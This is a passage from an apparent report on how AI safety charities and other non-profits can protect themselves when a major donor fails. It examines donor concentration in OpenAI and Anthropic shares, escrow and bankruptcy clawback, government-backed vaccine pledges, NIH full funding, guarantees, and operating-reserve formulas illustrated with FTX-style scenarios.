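The foundation's wealth, however, is almost entirely in OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its stake at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Under OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the rights pay off only if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. A large fall in the share price could make that target look out of reach and wipe out most of the rights' value while the equity was still worth a good deal.

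After the restructuring, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. They can redirect the foundation's money within its charitable mission. If the company were in trouble, they might hesitate to sell the foundation's shares, because a large sale by the foundation, as controlling owner, could frighten other investors. They may also be barred from trading if they know bad news before the public does.

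The foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 its OpenAI interests were worth at the end of the year. The restructuring took place only in October and shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the comparison is a little unfair. But it shows that a grantee can infer little about its next payment from the size of an endowment. A private foundation of that size would normally have to pay out more than $8 billion a year. OpenAI's non-profit has filed its tax returns as a public charity, which has no such minimum.

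After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for technical work that reduces the risks of AI, but set no deadline. The foundation says its current programmes cover life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. In September 2026, it announced projects that included public health data and forecasts for small farmers, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined its board. His appointment may make the foundation more interested in AI safety research, but a safety group can rely only on money that the foundation has promised it in a binding agreement.

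A fall in OpenAI's value could reduce that budget quickly. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its internal projections. A company can recover from a weak quarter, but a long slump would reduce both what a foundation with one main asset could give away and what it could raise by selling shares.

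### Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake

Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved Anthropic shares reportedly worth about $500 million into a non-profit. Unlike Anthropic's own fund, the non-profit does not belong to the company, so it could keep the proceeds of any shares it sold even if Anthropic later failed.

The transfer does not by itself give Coefficient Giving's grantees a right to that money. A group whose grant agreement is with the Good Ventures Foundation has a claim against that foundation, and Anthropic shares held by a different non-profit do not secure that claim. The group could ask which entity will pay and whether that entity already holds enough to cover the grant. University offices asked the Future Fund much the same questions in 2022. A funder can answer them more easily when the donor has already transferred the money.

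Most of Moskovitz's fortune has come from Meta and from Asana, the software company he co-founded, so his grantees do not depend on Anthropic alone. An AI safety group with several Anthropic employees as donors is in a weaker position. Those donors may give through a donor-advised fund, a private foundation and a trust, but this does not spread the group's risk if all three entities still hold Anthropic shares, because a single fall in the share price will hit them all at once.

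## How do escrowed and fully funded commitments work?

A donor who isn't ready to hand over several years of funding at once can still set aside the full amount when making the commitment and pay it out in instalments. In an escrow, a neutral third party holds the money, while in a fully funded commitment the funder may keep it, so the grantee needs to know what would stop the funder or its creditors from using it for something else.

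### From deposit to release

For example, a donor might promise five years of support to the research group that costs $1 million a year. The donor pays the first $1 million directly and deposits the other $4 million with a bank under an escrow agreement that all three sign. The bank holds the deposit under written instructions that neither the donor nor the group can change alone. Each January, the bank checks that the group has met the release condition and pays it $1 million.

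The simplest condition for releasing escrowed money is a date. A funder that wants more control can also require a document, such as an annual report or proof that the group is still a charity. A bank can confirm that a report has arrived, but it cannot judge the research, and it will usually hold on to the money if the two sides disagree. Requiring the donor's signature for each payment would be risky, because after a bankruptcy someone working for the donor's creditors would have to sign. The group would be safer if the bank had to pay unless it received, within 30 days, an objection on one of a few listed grounds.

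The agreement must also specify who gets the balance if the grantee closes or misses a condition. Most donors would want it back, but they could name a second charity instead, which leaves their creditors less to claim.

The bank does not guarantee the deposit's value. Investing it in shares would expose the group to a crash, as in a charitable trust, and a donor's promise to top up the account would be worth little if the donor's own wealth was in the same shares. Treasury bills avoid this risk, but inflation would still reduce what the deposit can buy. With inflation at 3 per cent a year, the last $1 million would buy only what about $888,000 buys today. The two sides can deal with this by agreeing that the group keeps the interest.

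### What a bankruptcy estate can claim

Blank Rome's *Escrow Agreements* (2020) explains that when a debtor goes bankrupt with only a contingent right to escrowed money, meaning one that depends on a later event, the bankruptcy estate gets only that right. In the example, the donor's estate would get the right to a refund if the group failed to meet its conditions, but it could not demand the money while the group kept to the agreement.

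Courts have applied this rule even when the debtor supplied the money. In one case, the trustee of a bankrupt property company wanted to close an escrow account that protected New York consumers and collect the balance (*In re Atlantic Gulf Communities Corp*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware). According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Should Escrow Accounts Funded by the Debtor be Property of the Estate*, the court held that the account was not part of the bankruptcy estate, although the company's contingent interest in it was. Donovan, writing for the law firm Weil, describes a similar ruling by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas explained that releasing the money to the debtor against the terms of the escrow would turn a conditional right into an unconditional one.

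State law determines who owns the deposit, and it varies. Many New York cases hold that the depositor keeps legal title until the condition is met, which could help the depositor's bankruptcy estate. But New York courts have also relied on the Bankruptcy Code to limit the estate to the debtor's contingent right. The outcome can depend on who created the escrow, who controls it, where the money came from and who gets any surplus, so careful drafting matters more than calling the arrangement an escrow. In the Fifth Circuit's *In the Matter of Douglas M. Kemp* (1995), a company was holding $50,000 connected with a bankrupt former employee. The court found that the money was not in escrow and belonged to his estate.

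Even a grantee that wins a dispute over escrowed money may have to wait for it. Brian Scanlon, a securities dealer, had settled a disciplinary case by agreeing to compensate people he had harmed. According to *Dzikowski v. NSAD Regulation, Inc. (In Re Scalon)*, his mother-in-law supplied $650,000 for an escrow account, and he filed for bankruptcy in August 1998. The bankruptcy trustee claimed the account. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the trustee in *In re Brian Douglas Scanlon* (2001), almost two and a half years after the filing. Scanlon's victims had an advantage that most grantees would lack, because the money came from a relative and not from Scanlon. A grantee relying on escrow should still keep enough cash to survive a long dispute.

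Escrow protects a grantee much less if the donor can take the money back at will, because the estate would probably inherit that power and use it. A right to replace the grantee with another charity is less dangerous to charities in general, but the original grantee could still lose the money. Even an ordinary right to a refund can bring money back to the estate, as it could have with the deposit on Lightcone's hotel. If a donor makes the escrow irrevocable and names a second charity to receive any surplus, the estate has almost nothing to inherit.

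### When the deposit came from fraud

Placing money with a third party in escrow does not stop a donor's estate from trying to claw it back. The deposit is itself a transfer, so the estate can challenge it if the donor was insolvent or was trying to cheat creditors. A Third Circuit opinion by Judge Fisher addressed what a trustee had to do to recover $6 million that a debtor had fraudulently moved into offshore trusts. If the donor deposited money stolen from customers, as FTX might have done, the customers could also argue that it had never belonged to the donor.

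Escrowed money may be easier for an estate to collect than a grant that a charity has spent, because it is all in one account. But the grantee would owe less than if the donor had paid the whole grant upfront. If a fraudulent donor prepaid $5 million, the estate could demand all of it from the grantee. If the donor paid $1 million and put $4 million in escrow, the estate could pursue the grantee for the $1 million and the account for the rest. If the estate won both claims, the grantee would lose $4 million in future income but would have to repay only $1 million.

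A deposit made long before the bankruptcy is safer, because the estate can challenge transfers only within the periods set by law. This works only if the donor gives up control of the money when making the deposit. If the donor could cancel the escrow at any time, a court might decide that each transfer took place only when the grantee was paid.

### Bonds that mature on payday

A foundation can fully fund a commitment without using an outside holder. To pay $1 million each January for five years, it could pay the first instalment now and buy four government bonds, each repaying $1 million just before one of the remaining instalments is due. At 4 per cent interest, the bonds would cost about $962,000, $925,000, $889,000 and $855,000, or $3.63 million in all. The foundation would lose money from a rise in interest rates only if it had to sell a bond early.

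This would have protected the foundation in the earlier example, which received $50 million in AI shares and promised ten groups $4 million each over four years. It could have covered all $40 million by selling about $37.8 million of the shares as soon as it received them, before tax and dealing costs, and keeping the proceeds in cash and bonds. An 80 per cent crash would then have cut the remaining $12.2 million of shares to about $2.4 million, but the foundation would still have paid every group in full. In exchange for grants that did not depend on one company's shares, it would have given up most of the gain if those shares had risen.

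Under US tax rules, money that a private foundation sets aside generally counts towards its required annual payout only when the foundation pays it to the grantee, unless the IRS approves the arrangement in advance. A foundation that buys bonds to cover a grant's later years may therefore still have to make other grants in the year it buys them.

### Earmarks and legal segregation

A foundation's board can pass a resolution that reserves $4 million for a research group, then reverse it at the next meeting. Moving the money to an account labeled with the group's name makes the plan easier to follow, but the foundation still owns the money, and its creditors can claim the account if it loses a lawsuit. The Future Fund's budget for regrantors seems to have lacked even a separate account.

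A binding grant agreement lets the group sue if the board changes its mind, but the group would still be an unsecured creditor if the foundation failed. To put the group ahead of other creditors, the foundation could grant it a security interest in the bonds, much as a homeowner gives a mortgage lender a claim on the house. Or the foundation could transfer the bonds to an escrow agent or an independent trustee, so it no longer controls them.

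How much protection a grantee needs depends on the funder. A foundation with no debts and a diversified endowment is unlikely to go bankrupt, so a binding agreement and matching bonds should be enough. Escrow is better suited to a company, or to a foundation with large grant commitments and a single volatile asset. A grantee can test the arrangement by asking whether the funder could spend the money on something else without anyone's permission.

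### The World Bank's backing for vaccine pledges

Donors can't use money they have set aside for anything else, so some large donors have instead asked a financially stronger institution to bear the risk that they will not pay. The Advance Market Commitment for pneumococcal vaccines used this arrangement to protect drug companies. The companies were much like a grantee with a multi-year promise, because they had to build factories long before most of the money was due.

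Five governments and one foundation promised $1.5 billion. Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poorer countries, lists the pledges in *How it works*: $635 million from Italy, $485 million from the UK, $200 million from Canada, $80 million from Russia, and $50 million each from Norway and the Gates Foundation. The Gates Foundation's *International Bank for Reconstruction and Development* (2009) dates its grant to January 2009, with a seven-year term. Manufacturers had to promise ten years' supply at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, each received a share of the $1.5 billion as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses. A company that offered 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, could earn an extra $375 million.

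The World Bank collected the donors' payments and passed them on when the conditions were met. According to its *IBRD Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2016), the Bank also agreed that if a donor paid late or not at all, and the money already received from all donors fell short, it would pay the amount then due from that donor out of its own funds. It valued this exposure at $379 million in June 2015 and $282 million a year later.

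The World Bank held the donors' payments on its own balance sheet, not in escrow, and recorded a matching debt, so manufacturers relied on the Bank's solvency. That risk was reasonable because the Bank is one of the world's safest borrowers, but the same arrangement with a smaller intermediary might be less safe for a grantee.

### Borrowing against government pledges

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity that the UK and France launched in 2006, passes the risk of non-payment to investors. It sells bonds, gives the proceeds to Gavi and repays investors as governments pay their pledges. Gavi can therefore spend money years before the governments provide it. IFFIm (2026) counts about $9.7 billion in pledges from 11 governments, payable through 2037.

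Investors will lend against these pledges because the governments cannot easily withdraw them. IFFIm explains that each government signs a grant agreement with Gavi that fixes the payment schedule, and Gavi then transfers its rights to IFFIm by deed. The government's lawyers must confirm that it had the authority to sign, and IFFIm's lawyers must confirm that the agreement is enforceable. Governments may still pay less if a country that Gavi supports falls at least six months behind on its debts to the International Monetary Fund.

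IFFIm protects investors against that by borrowing less than the pledges are worth. At the end of 2025, it could borrow up to 76.2 per cent of their present value, and its net borrowing was 60.3 per cent, according to its accounts. It also keeps enough cash to cover a year of debt payments. Some governments have occasionally paid late for administrative reasons, without material harm. By the end of 2025, IFFIm had passed about $6.6 billion to Gavi.

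The arrangement has been cheap. Since 2006 IFFIm has paid an average of 0.36 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 0.26 for the governments themselves, a difference of $1 million a year on $1 billion of debt. In October 2024 IFFIm borrowed $1 billion for three years at about 0.2 percentage points more than the US Treasury would have paid.

Gavi's ordinary pledges are less dependable. Gavi's *AFC Chair Report* (2026) warned that its cash could fall sharply in the second half of 2026 because donors had yet to confirm and pay what they had pledged. Donor Tracker's *Beyond the headline* (2026) found that $800 million of the $9 billion Gavi had reported for its current programme was money that Britain, Germany and Norway had committed earlier, and that the United States had not yet paid anything.

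A private donor could take the same legal steps, but lenders would charge more to lend against its pledge than against a government's, or demand assets as security. Governments can raise taxes to pay what they owe, while a donor whose wealth is shares in one company depends on the shares keeping their value. Lenders would not lend at all against a pledge that the donor could revoke.

### What full funding cost American researchers

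The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually approves a grant for several years but pays for each year from that year's budget. Since 2025, it has committed the whole cost of many more grants from a single year's budget. Researchers draw the money as they need it and must still file annual progress reports, so this arrangement is closer to a fully funded commitment than to a prepaid grant.

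The Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) estimates that NIH fully funded 10 per cent of its new and competitively renewed research project grants in the 2024 fiscal year and 25 per cent in 2025. The sum for fully funded grants rose from $964 million to $2.1 billion. In 2025 the number of competitive awards of all types fell by 19 per cent. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers who won an R01, the agency's standard research grant, fell from 7,720 to 5,885. The chance of winning one fell from 27 to 20 per cent for established researchers and from 26 to 19 per cent for those within ten years of their degree.

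Full funding was only part of the reason new awards fell. NIH (2026) reported that its spending on research project grants rose by 3 per cent in 2025, while the number of new awards fell and their average cost rose, which it attributed partly to full funding. Applications also increased, which would have lowered the success rate anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* likewise concluded that the policy had probably contributed to the drop in awards.

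The change to full funding cuts the number of new grants most in the first year. An agency with $100 million a year that makes five-year grants of $1 million a year normally spends $80 million on grants already under way and $20 million on starting 20 new ones. If it has to fund every new grant in full, the same $20 million pays for only four. As the old grants end, it can start eight the next year, then 12, then 16, and 20 again in the fifth year. By then it has made 40 fewer grants than it otherwise would have, and the $200 million they would have received becomes money permanently held in advance for other researchers.

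NIH's 2026 figures fit that pattern to some extent. It made 15,680 competitive awards, only 2 per cent fewer than in 2024, even though it fully funded 22 per cent of its competitive research project grants, at a cost of $1.9 billion. Grants it had fully funded in 2025 needed no new money in 2026, which probably helped it keep making new awards. But the total number of awards, including yearly payments on existing grants, fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600. NIH also kept the cost down by choosing short grants. More than half of the research projects it fully funded in 2026 were two-year exploratory awards.

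On 3 February 2026, Congress passed a spending law that capped the amount NIH could commit this way in the 2026 fiscal year at the 2025 level, as AAMC's *NIH forward funding* explains. In October 2026 NIH announced a record number of grants to early-career researchers, so the previous year's fall in their success rate may not last.

A new funder with no existing grants would avoid this budget squeeze, though it would still start fewer projects in its first years. An established funder could phase in full funding over several years, or begin with its shortest grants. Full funding also does not protect a grantee from a funder that wants to stop. NIH, for example, can terminate a fully funded grant and keep any money the researcher has not yet drawn.

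### Guarantees and insurance

A bank guarantee could protect a grantee while leaving the donor's money invested. The bank promises to pay if the donor does not, usually through a standby letter of credit. If the donor went bankrupt, the bank would pay the grantee from its own funds and then try to collect from the donor's bankruptcy estate.

The World Bank's 2016 prices give a rough idea of what a guarantee costs, although it guarantees projects in its member countries, not charities' grants. It charged a guarantee fee of 0.5 to 1 per cent, plus 0.25 per cent at the start and an initiation fee of at least $100,000. Suppose a bank guaranteed the research group's last four instalments on those terms and charged the top rate each year on the amount still unpaid. The guarantee fees would total about $100,000 and the charges at the start another $110,000, or about $210,000 in all. Setting the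 money aside in Treasury bills would cost the donor about $320,000 in lost returns, on the assumptions used earlier for prepaid grants. The guarantee would be cheaper in this case, but it would be a poor choice for a $100,000 grant because the initiation fee alone would be at least as large as the grant.

A private donor is unlikely to get those terms. The World Bank could charge so little partly because it required the government of the country concerned to promise to repay it. A commercial bank would probably want the donor to deposit cash or shares as security. If it wanted cash, the donor might as well put the money in escrow and save the fee. If it accepted shares, it would probably ask for more of them when the price fell, which is when the donor would have least to spare. In the example, a guarantee would stop being worthwhile if its total cost reached a little over 3 per cent a year.

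Insurance seems even harder to get. Companies can insure against unpaid invoices, but there appears to be no standard policy for a charity whose donor fails. An insurer would struggle to price the risk of one person's fortune collapsing, and if it covered many of that donor's grantees, they would all claim at once. At the 3 to 4 per cent yearly risk of failure assumed earlier, covering $4 million in unpaid instalments would cost at least $120,000 to $160,000 in the first year, before the insurer added its expenses and profit.

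## How large a reserve should a grantee hold?

Prepaid grants, escrow and guarantees all depend on the donor's cooperation. A grantee can also protect itself by saving some of its unrestricted income in an operating reserve. The reserve can cover salaries while the grantee looks for a new funder, whether the old one went bankrupt or chose not to renew, and it can help pay a clawback settlement.

### What counts as a reserve

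The Charity Commission's *Charity reserves*, its guidance for trustees in England and Wales, defines reserves as unrestricted funds that a charity can spend on any of its purposes. *Thinking about … charity reserves* (Mills, Hopgood and Cairns, 2022) similarly defines them as unrestricted money that can be turned into cash quickly and is not set aside for something else. Reserves therefore exclude grants for named projects, the charity's offices and any endowment it must keep. A $5 million endowment that earns 4 per cent provides $200,000 a year, which is less than one month's spending for a group that spends $250,000 a month.

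Suppose that group has $3 million in the bank, which looks like enough for a year. Of that, $1.5 million comes from restricted grants, $300,000 will pay for computing under a signed contract, and the board has set aside $200,000 for an office move. The reserve is the remaining $1 million, or four months' spending. In a crisis the board could cancel the move and free another $200,000, but it could not use the restricted grants to pay staff on other projects. Those grants would still support their own projects, unless they came from the failed donor and the group was afraid to spend them, as 1Day Sooner was in 2022.

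Trustees often miscalculate their reserves. The Charity Commission's 2018 review, *Charity reserves policies*, found that fewer than a quarter of the larger charities sampled had stated their reserves correctly. Many trustees had counted all unrestricted funds, including money tied up in buildings. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, the charities had reported £2 billion more than the correct total of £1.5 billion.

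### A rule for the size

Candid's *How much should my nonprofit have in its operating reserve?* gives the usual American target as three to six months' expenses, with one full payroll as the minimum and two years' budget as the maximum. The Charity Commission sets no standard level and tells trustees to consider how reliable each source of income is. *Surviving the Black Swan Event* (Irvin and Furneaux, 2021) calculates targets for 25 types of non-profit from the volatility of their income, and some needed reserves equal to a full year's expenses.

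None of these targets deals specifically with the loss of one large funder. A grantee can estimate the reserve it needs for that with a simple formula, which is a rough planning aid and not an accounting standard:

R = T × c × (s − k) + L

R is the reserve, and T is the number of months needed to replace the funder. Monthly spending is c, s is the funder's share of income, and k is the share of spending that the grantee can cut immediately. L is money the grantee may have to return. The formula assumes that income matched spending before the funder failed. If the cuts are at least as large as the lost income, R equals L.

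Suppose a group receives and spends $250,000 a month, with 60 per cent of its income coming from one donor. It can cut its spending by 20 per cent immediately and needs nine months to replace the donor. If the donor's money stops, the group loses $150,000 a month and saves $50,000, leaving a shortfall of $100,000 a month, or $900,000 over nine months. If it might also have to return $500,000, it needs a reserve of $1.4 million, or 5.6 months of its normal spending.

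The table shows the reserve the group would need for other values of T and s, with the equivalent in months of normal spending in brackets.

| Failing funder's share of income | 6 months to replace | 9 months to replace | 12 months to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | $0.80 million (3.2) | $0.95 million (3.8) | $1.10 million (4.4) |
| 60 per cent | $1.10 million (4.4) | $1.40 million (5.6) | $1.70 million (6.8) |
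| 80 per cent | $1.40 million (5.6) | $1.85 million (7.4) | $2.30 million (9.2) |

An AI safety grantee could realistically wait nine months for replacement funding. A full round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including payment, can take about that long. Coefficient Giving is usually quicker, but a large donor's collapse would send many applicants to the same few funders at once.

Cuts that take longer to make can also reduce the reserve a group needs. If the group could cut another 20 per cent of its spending after three months, by ending a lease or letting contracts expire, its shortfall would halve for the last six months and it would need $300,000 less. Prepayment can reduce the reserve further. If the donor had already paid for the next six months, the group would have to cover only three months itself, unless a bankruptcy estate reclaimed the money.

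L is the hardest figure to estimate. A donor who provides 60 per cent of this group's income pays it $3.6 million over two years, the period in which US bankruptcy law most readily exposes gifts to clawback. Being able to return all of that would raise the reserve to $4.5 million, or 18 months' spending, which few groups could save. Even a settlement at the rate Lightcone offered FTX's estate, an offer the estate rejected, would cost this group $630,000. If the donor is solvent and earned its money honestly, L may reasonably be zero, and the group needs a reserve of only $900,000.

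### What non-profits have saved

Most American non-profits have less than 5.6 months' cash. *2025 National State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey Findings* (Miller, Talansky and Deshmukh, 2025) covers 2,206 organisations surveyed by the Nonprofit Finance Fund, a non-profit lender. At the end of the 2024 financial year, 52 per cent had three months' cash or less, including 18 per cent with a month or less, and only 20 per cent had more than six months. These figures may include restricted money, which would overstate reserves. On the other hand, two-thirds of respondents had a reserve fund separate from their operating cash.

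Non-profits' savings improved during the pandemic, when donors and governments gave more freely. The share of non-profits with three months' cash or less fell from 50 per cent in 2017 to 39 per cent in 2021, before rising again. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in which 39 per cent of non-profits ran a deficit in the 2025 financial year, up from 22 per cent in 2022. Of those in deficit, 56 per cent cited lower-than-expected income from foundations, according to NonProfit PRO's *State of Nonprofits 2026* (2026).

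Young organisations tend to have smaller reserves. Researchers at the University of Birmingham found that English and Welsh charities under 25 years old typically had about three and a half months' reserves before the pandemic, while those over 50 had more than six. Most AI safety groups are far younger than 25. Growing may not solve the problem, since Calabrese found in *Running on Empty* that an American non-profit's size did little to predict its reserves. In Scotland, 17 per cent of all charities had less than three months' reserves in 2023, compared with almost a third of large ones (SCVO, 2025).

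### Do reserves help in a crisis?

Many organisations drew on their savings in the 2008 recession. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofits Speaking for Themselves* cites a survey by the San Francisco Bay Area's United Way in which 41 per cent of respondents had used reserves for current expenses or planned to. Calabrese (2018), in *Do Operating Reserves Stabilize Spending by Nonprofit Organizations?*, analysed American data from 1995 to 2011 and found that reserves only slightly narrowed the gap between actual and normal spending in downturns. He concluded that six months' reserves are too little to keep all spending on course, but may be enough to cover part of the gap while managers look for alternatives. The formula above is meant to cover only part of the gap, because it assumes immediate cuts.

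Evidence from the pandemic is somewhat more encouraging. Dyana Mason and Mirae Kim found in early 2020 that non-profits with larger rainy-day funds were more likely to avoid redundancies and programme cuts (The Conversation's *Pandemic aid helped nonprofits, but many are still struggling*). Hoang, Maher and Nkrumah (2024) found that non-profits in Nebraska and Iowa with larger reserves made fewer budget cuts, and that those with more varied income had fewer disruptions to services or supplies (*Examining Nonprofit Financial Condition and Resiliency Strategies in Response to COVID-19*). Their main analysis covered at most 63 organisations, and reserves may not explain the whole difference, because good managers may both save more and handle a crisis better.

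Few British charities failed for lack of savings during the pandemic, though more than a quarter entered it with under three months' reserves. Mills and colleagues report that closures did not increase. They credit emergency grants, lower spending while activities stopped, and the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of staff who could not work. AI safety groups could not count on similar government help if a donor collapsed, so this record is weak evidence of how they would cope without reserves.

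### How long AI safety groups can last

AI safety groups seem to publish their runway, the time until their money runs out, more often than a formal reserve policy. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) said the research group could cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026 and needed $2.4 million to continue until June 2027. A runway can include restricted grants and even promised instalments, so a donor's failure could suddenly shorten it.

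Growth can also shorten the time a reserve lasts. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, had about $1.8 million in its charitable arm, enough to cover 5.6 months of its planned $3.87 million budget for the year (Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI Preparedness Polling and Education*). At its 2025 rate of spending, the same money would have lasted 19 months. The institute also relied heavily on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supplied $1.635 million over the previous year through two grants.

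The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, appealed for donations in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days. It later closed, according to *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*. Its usual donors had declined to support it, so a larger reserve might only have delayed the closure. But with a six-month reserve, it could have approached more donors or given its staff longer to find other jobs.

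### Will funders think the grantee is too rich?

A large reserve, like a large prepaid grant, can make a group look too rich to need help. The Australian and New Zealand accountancy body CA ANZ (2020) warns that funders may also suspect the group is not doing all the work it could. British trustees have a legal duty to spend income within a reasonable time, and the Charity Commission warns that keeping reserves without good reason may be a breach of trust. But the Commission notes that some funders refuse to fund charities with very low reserves because their finances look unstable.

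A group can answer much of this objection by publishing its reserve policy. British charities must include their policy and the size of their reserve in their annual reports, and an American group could do the same voluntarily. The group in the example could publish its formula and explain that it is saving $1.4 million because one donor provides 60 per cent of its income. A funder could then challenge an assumption, such as the nine months, instead of guessing why the balance was so large. The group should also state when it would spend the reserve and when it would stop adding to it.

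The group would need more than nine years to build a $1.4 million reserve if it saved 5 per cent of its $3 million yearly income. Restricted grants make saving harder, and 64 per cent of the organisations in Miller and colleagues' survey said that less than half of their grants and donations were unrestricted. *It's Time to End Nonprofits' Hand-to-Mouth Way of Life*, an article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, proposes that funders require applicants to have three months' reserves or a plan to build them, and consider letting grantees keep interest and unspent grant money for this purpose.

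Some funders give money specifically for reserves. The Kendeda Fund, an American foundation, invited 37 existing grantees to apply for such grants, as it describes in *Operating Reserves for Organizational Resilience*. Most had budgets under $5 million and less than six months' reserves. The fund also offered each grantee up to $30,000 to improve its fundraising. Such a grant lets a group build a reserve without cutting its current work, and a funder that paid for the reserve is unlikely to penalize the group later for having it.

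Other substitutes for cash may fail when a group needs them. *Nonprofit Leader Perceptions of Operating Reserves and Their Substitutes* found that experienced leaders saw the ability to borrow and donor networks as legitimate alternatives to a reserve. But Nonprofit Quarterly reports that 46 per cent of organisations in Michigan found it harder to get a line of credit in 2008. An AI safety group's other donors may also be short of money if a fall in AI shares caused the crisis.

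### Sharing an emergency fund

Several groups could share one reserve so that each needs to save less. Suppose ten groups each need $1.4 million if their main donor fails. They would need $14 million in total if they saved separately. Now suppose each depends on a different donor, with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. A shared fund of $2.8 million could cover the needs of two groups, and the chance of three or more losing their donors in the same year would be about 1 per cent. But if all ten relied on the same donor and it failed, each would receive $280,000 from the fund, little more than a month's spending.

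A pooled fund works best if its members have different donors and its own money comes from people unlikely to lose their money at the same time. AI safety does not appear to have a standing fund for this purpose. Open Philanthropy's emergency programme in 2022 did a similar job, but it existed only because a large funder with no money in FTX chose to help.

New York created an emergency loan fund for the city's arts and human services organisations in 2020. *COVID-19 & Cash Reserves* (2020) describes how its publisher, Nonprofit Finance Fund, began managing the interest-free loans on 27 March. Many of the hundreds of applicants lacked cash reserves. Loans suit a group waiting for a late payment, but a group that has permanently lost a donor may be unable to repay one, so a fund for that risk would probably have to make grants.

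### When every funder owns AI shares

Having several funders reduces risk only if they are unlikely to fail together. Suppose three donors each provide 20 per cent of a grantee's income, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If one fails, the grantee can make up the loss by immediately cutting its spending by 20 per cent. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 1 in 8,000 if the risks are independent, but 1 in 20 if the donors all hold the same AI shares and would fail in the same crash. In the second case, the grantee should treat them as one donor with a 60 per cent share.

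Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and that he expects medium-sized donors to play a large part (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Having twenty such donors would protect a group if one changed their mind, but not if all twenty worked at Anthropic and its shares fell.

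Larger funders also have ties to Anthropic. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also invested in that round. All three were already rich from other technology companies, so a fall in Anthropic's shares alone would not ruin them. But much of Moskovitz's and Schmidt's wealth came from Meta and Google, which are investing heavily in AI and could fall in the same slump.

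A grantee can estimate this shared risk from the proportion of each funder's wealth that is in AI shares. Suppose one funder provides 30 per cent of the group's income and holds only AI shares, another provides 20 per cent and has a quarter of its wealth in them, and a third provides 10 per cent and has none. If those shares fell by 80 per cent and each funder cut its giving in proportion to its losses, the group would lose 28 per cent of its income. Leaving aside any clawback, it would need $180,000 in reserve to last nine months. If the first two funders stopped giving, it would need $675,000. The higher figure is safer to plan for, because funders may pause new grants while they work out what they can still afford.

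Contributions can fall sharply even when few donors go bankrupt. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Deconstructing the Not-So-Great Nonprofit Recession* reports that contributions to five of the largest providers of donor-advised funds fell by 20 to 54 per cent from 2007 to 2008. The funds could still make grants from money they already held, so charities did not necessarily lose income as quickly.

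## Which structures would have protected the organisations FTX funded?

FTX's grantees lost promised money they had not yet received, and they risked having to return money they had already been paid. An arrangement that protects against the first problem can do little about the second.

### One grant and two kinds of collapse

A donor promises a hypothetical research group $6 million over three years, with each year's money due when the year begins. The group spends $2 million a year at an even pace. The donor collapses at the end of the tenth month, when the group has spent $1.67 million.

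In the first case, the donor was honest, and was solvent when it paid, but held all its wealth in one asset whose price has since fallen by 80 per cent. With yearly instalments, the group has received $2 million and has $0.33 million left, enough for two months. It loses the other $4 million, except for what it recovers through an unsecured claim. At the 20 cents on the dollar assumed earlier, that claim might bring in $800,000 two years later.

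If the donor had prepaid the whole grant, the group would still have $4.33 million, enough for 26 months. It would have the same total if the donor had paid the first $2 million directly and put the other $4 million into government bonds in escrow. A separate foundation holding the donor's own asset would have helped much less, because its $4 million would have shrunk to $0.8 million. The unsecured claim might bring in at least that much, though the foundation could pay on time.

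If the donor was a fraud, its bankruptcy estate may demand back everything the group received. The group paid yearly could face a claim for $2 million while holding $0.33 million, and the prepaid group could face one for all $6 million while holding $4.33 million. The table adds a group that is paid yearly and has saved $1 million from other donors.

| Where the money was | Honest donor, asset falls 80 per cent | Fraudulent donor |
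|---|---|---|
| Yearly instalments, balance only promised | $0.33 million in hand (2 months), plus an unsecured claim for $4 million | Possible claim for $2 million against $0.33 million in hand |
| Whole grant prepaid | $4.33 million in hand (26 months) | Possible claim for $6 million against $4.33 million in hand |
| Balance in escrowed government bonds | $0.33 million in hand and $4 million in escrow (26 months) | Possible claim for $2 million against $0.33 million in hand; the estate may also pursue the escrow |
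| Balance in a foundation holding the donor's asset | $0.33 million in hand and $0.8 million in the foundation (7 months) | Possible claim for $2 million against $0.33 million in hand; the foundation's asset may be worthless or claimed too |
| Yearly instalments plus a $1 million reserve | $1.33 million in hand (8 months) | Possible claim for $2 million against $1.33 million in hand |

Prepayment therefore protects a group very well against a price fall, but it triples the sum a fraudulent donor's estate can demand. Whether the donor paid yearly or in advance, the estate's claim exceeds the group's cash by $1.67 million, the amount the group has spent. The prepaid group can keep the shortfall at that level only if it stops spending at once, and then it can't use its 26 months of funding.

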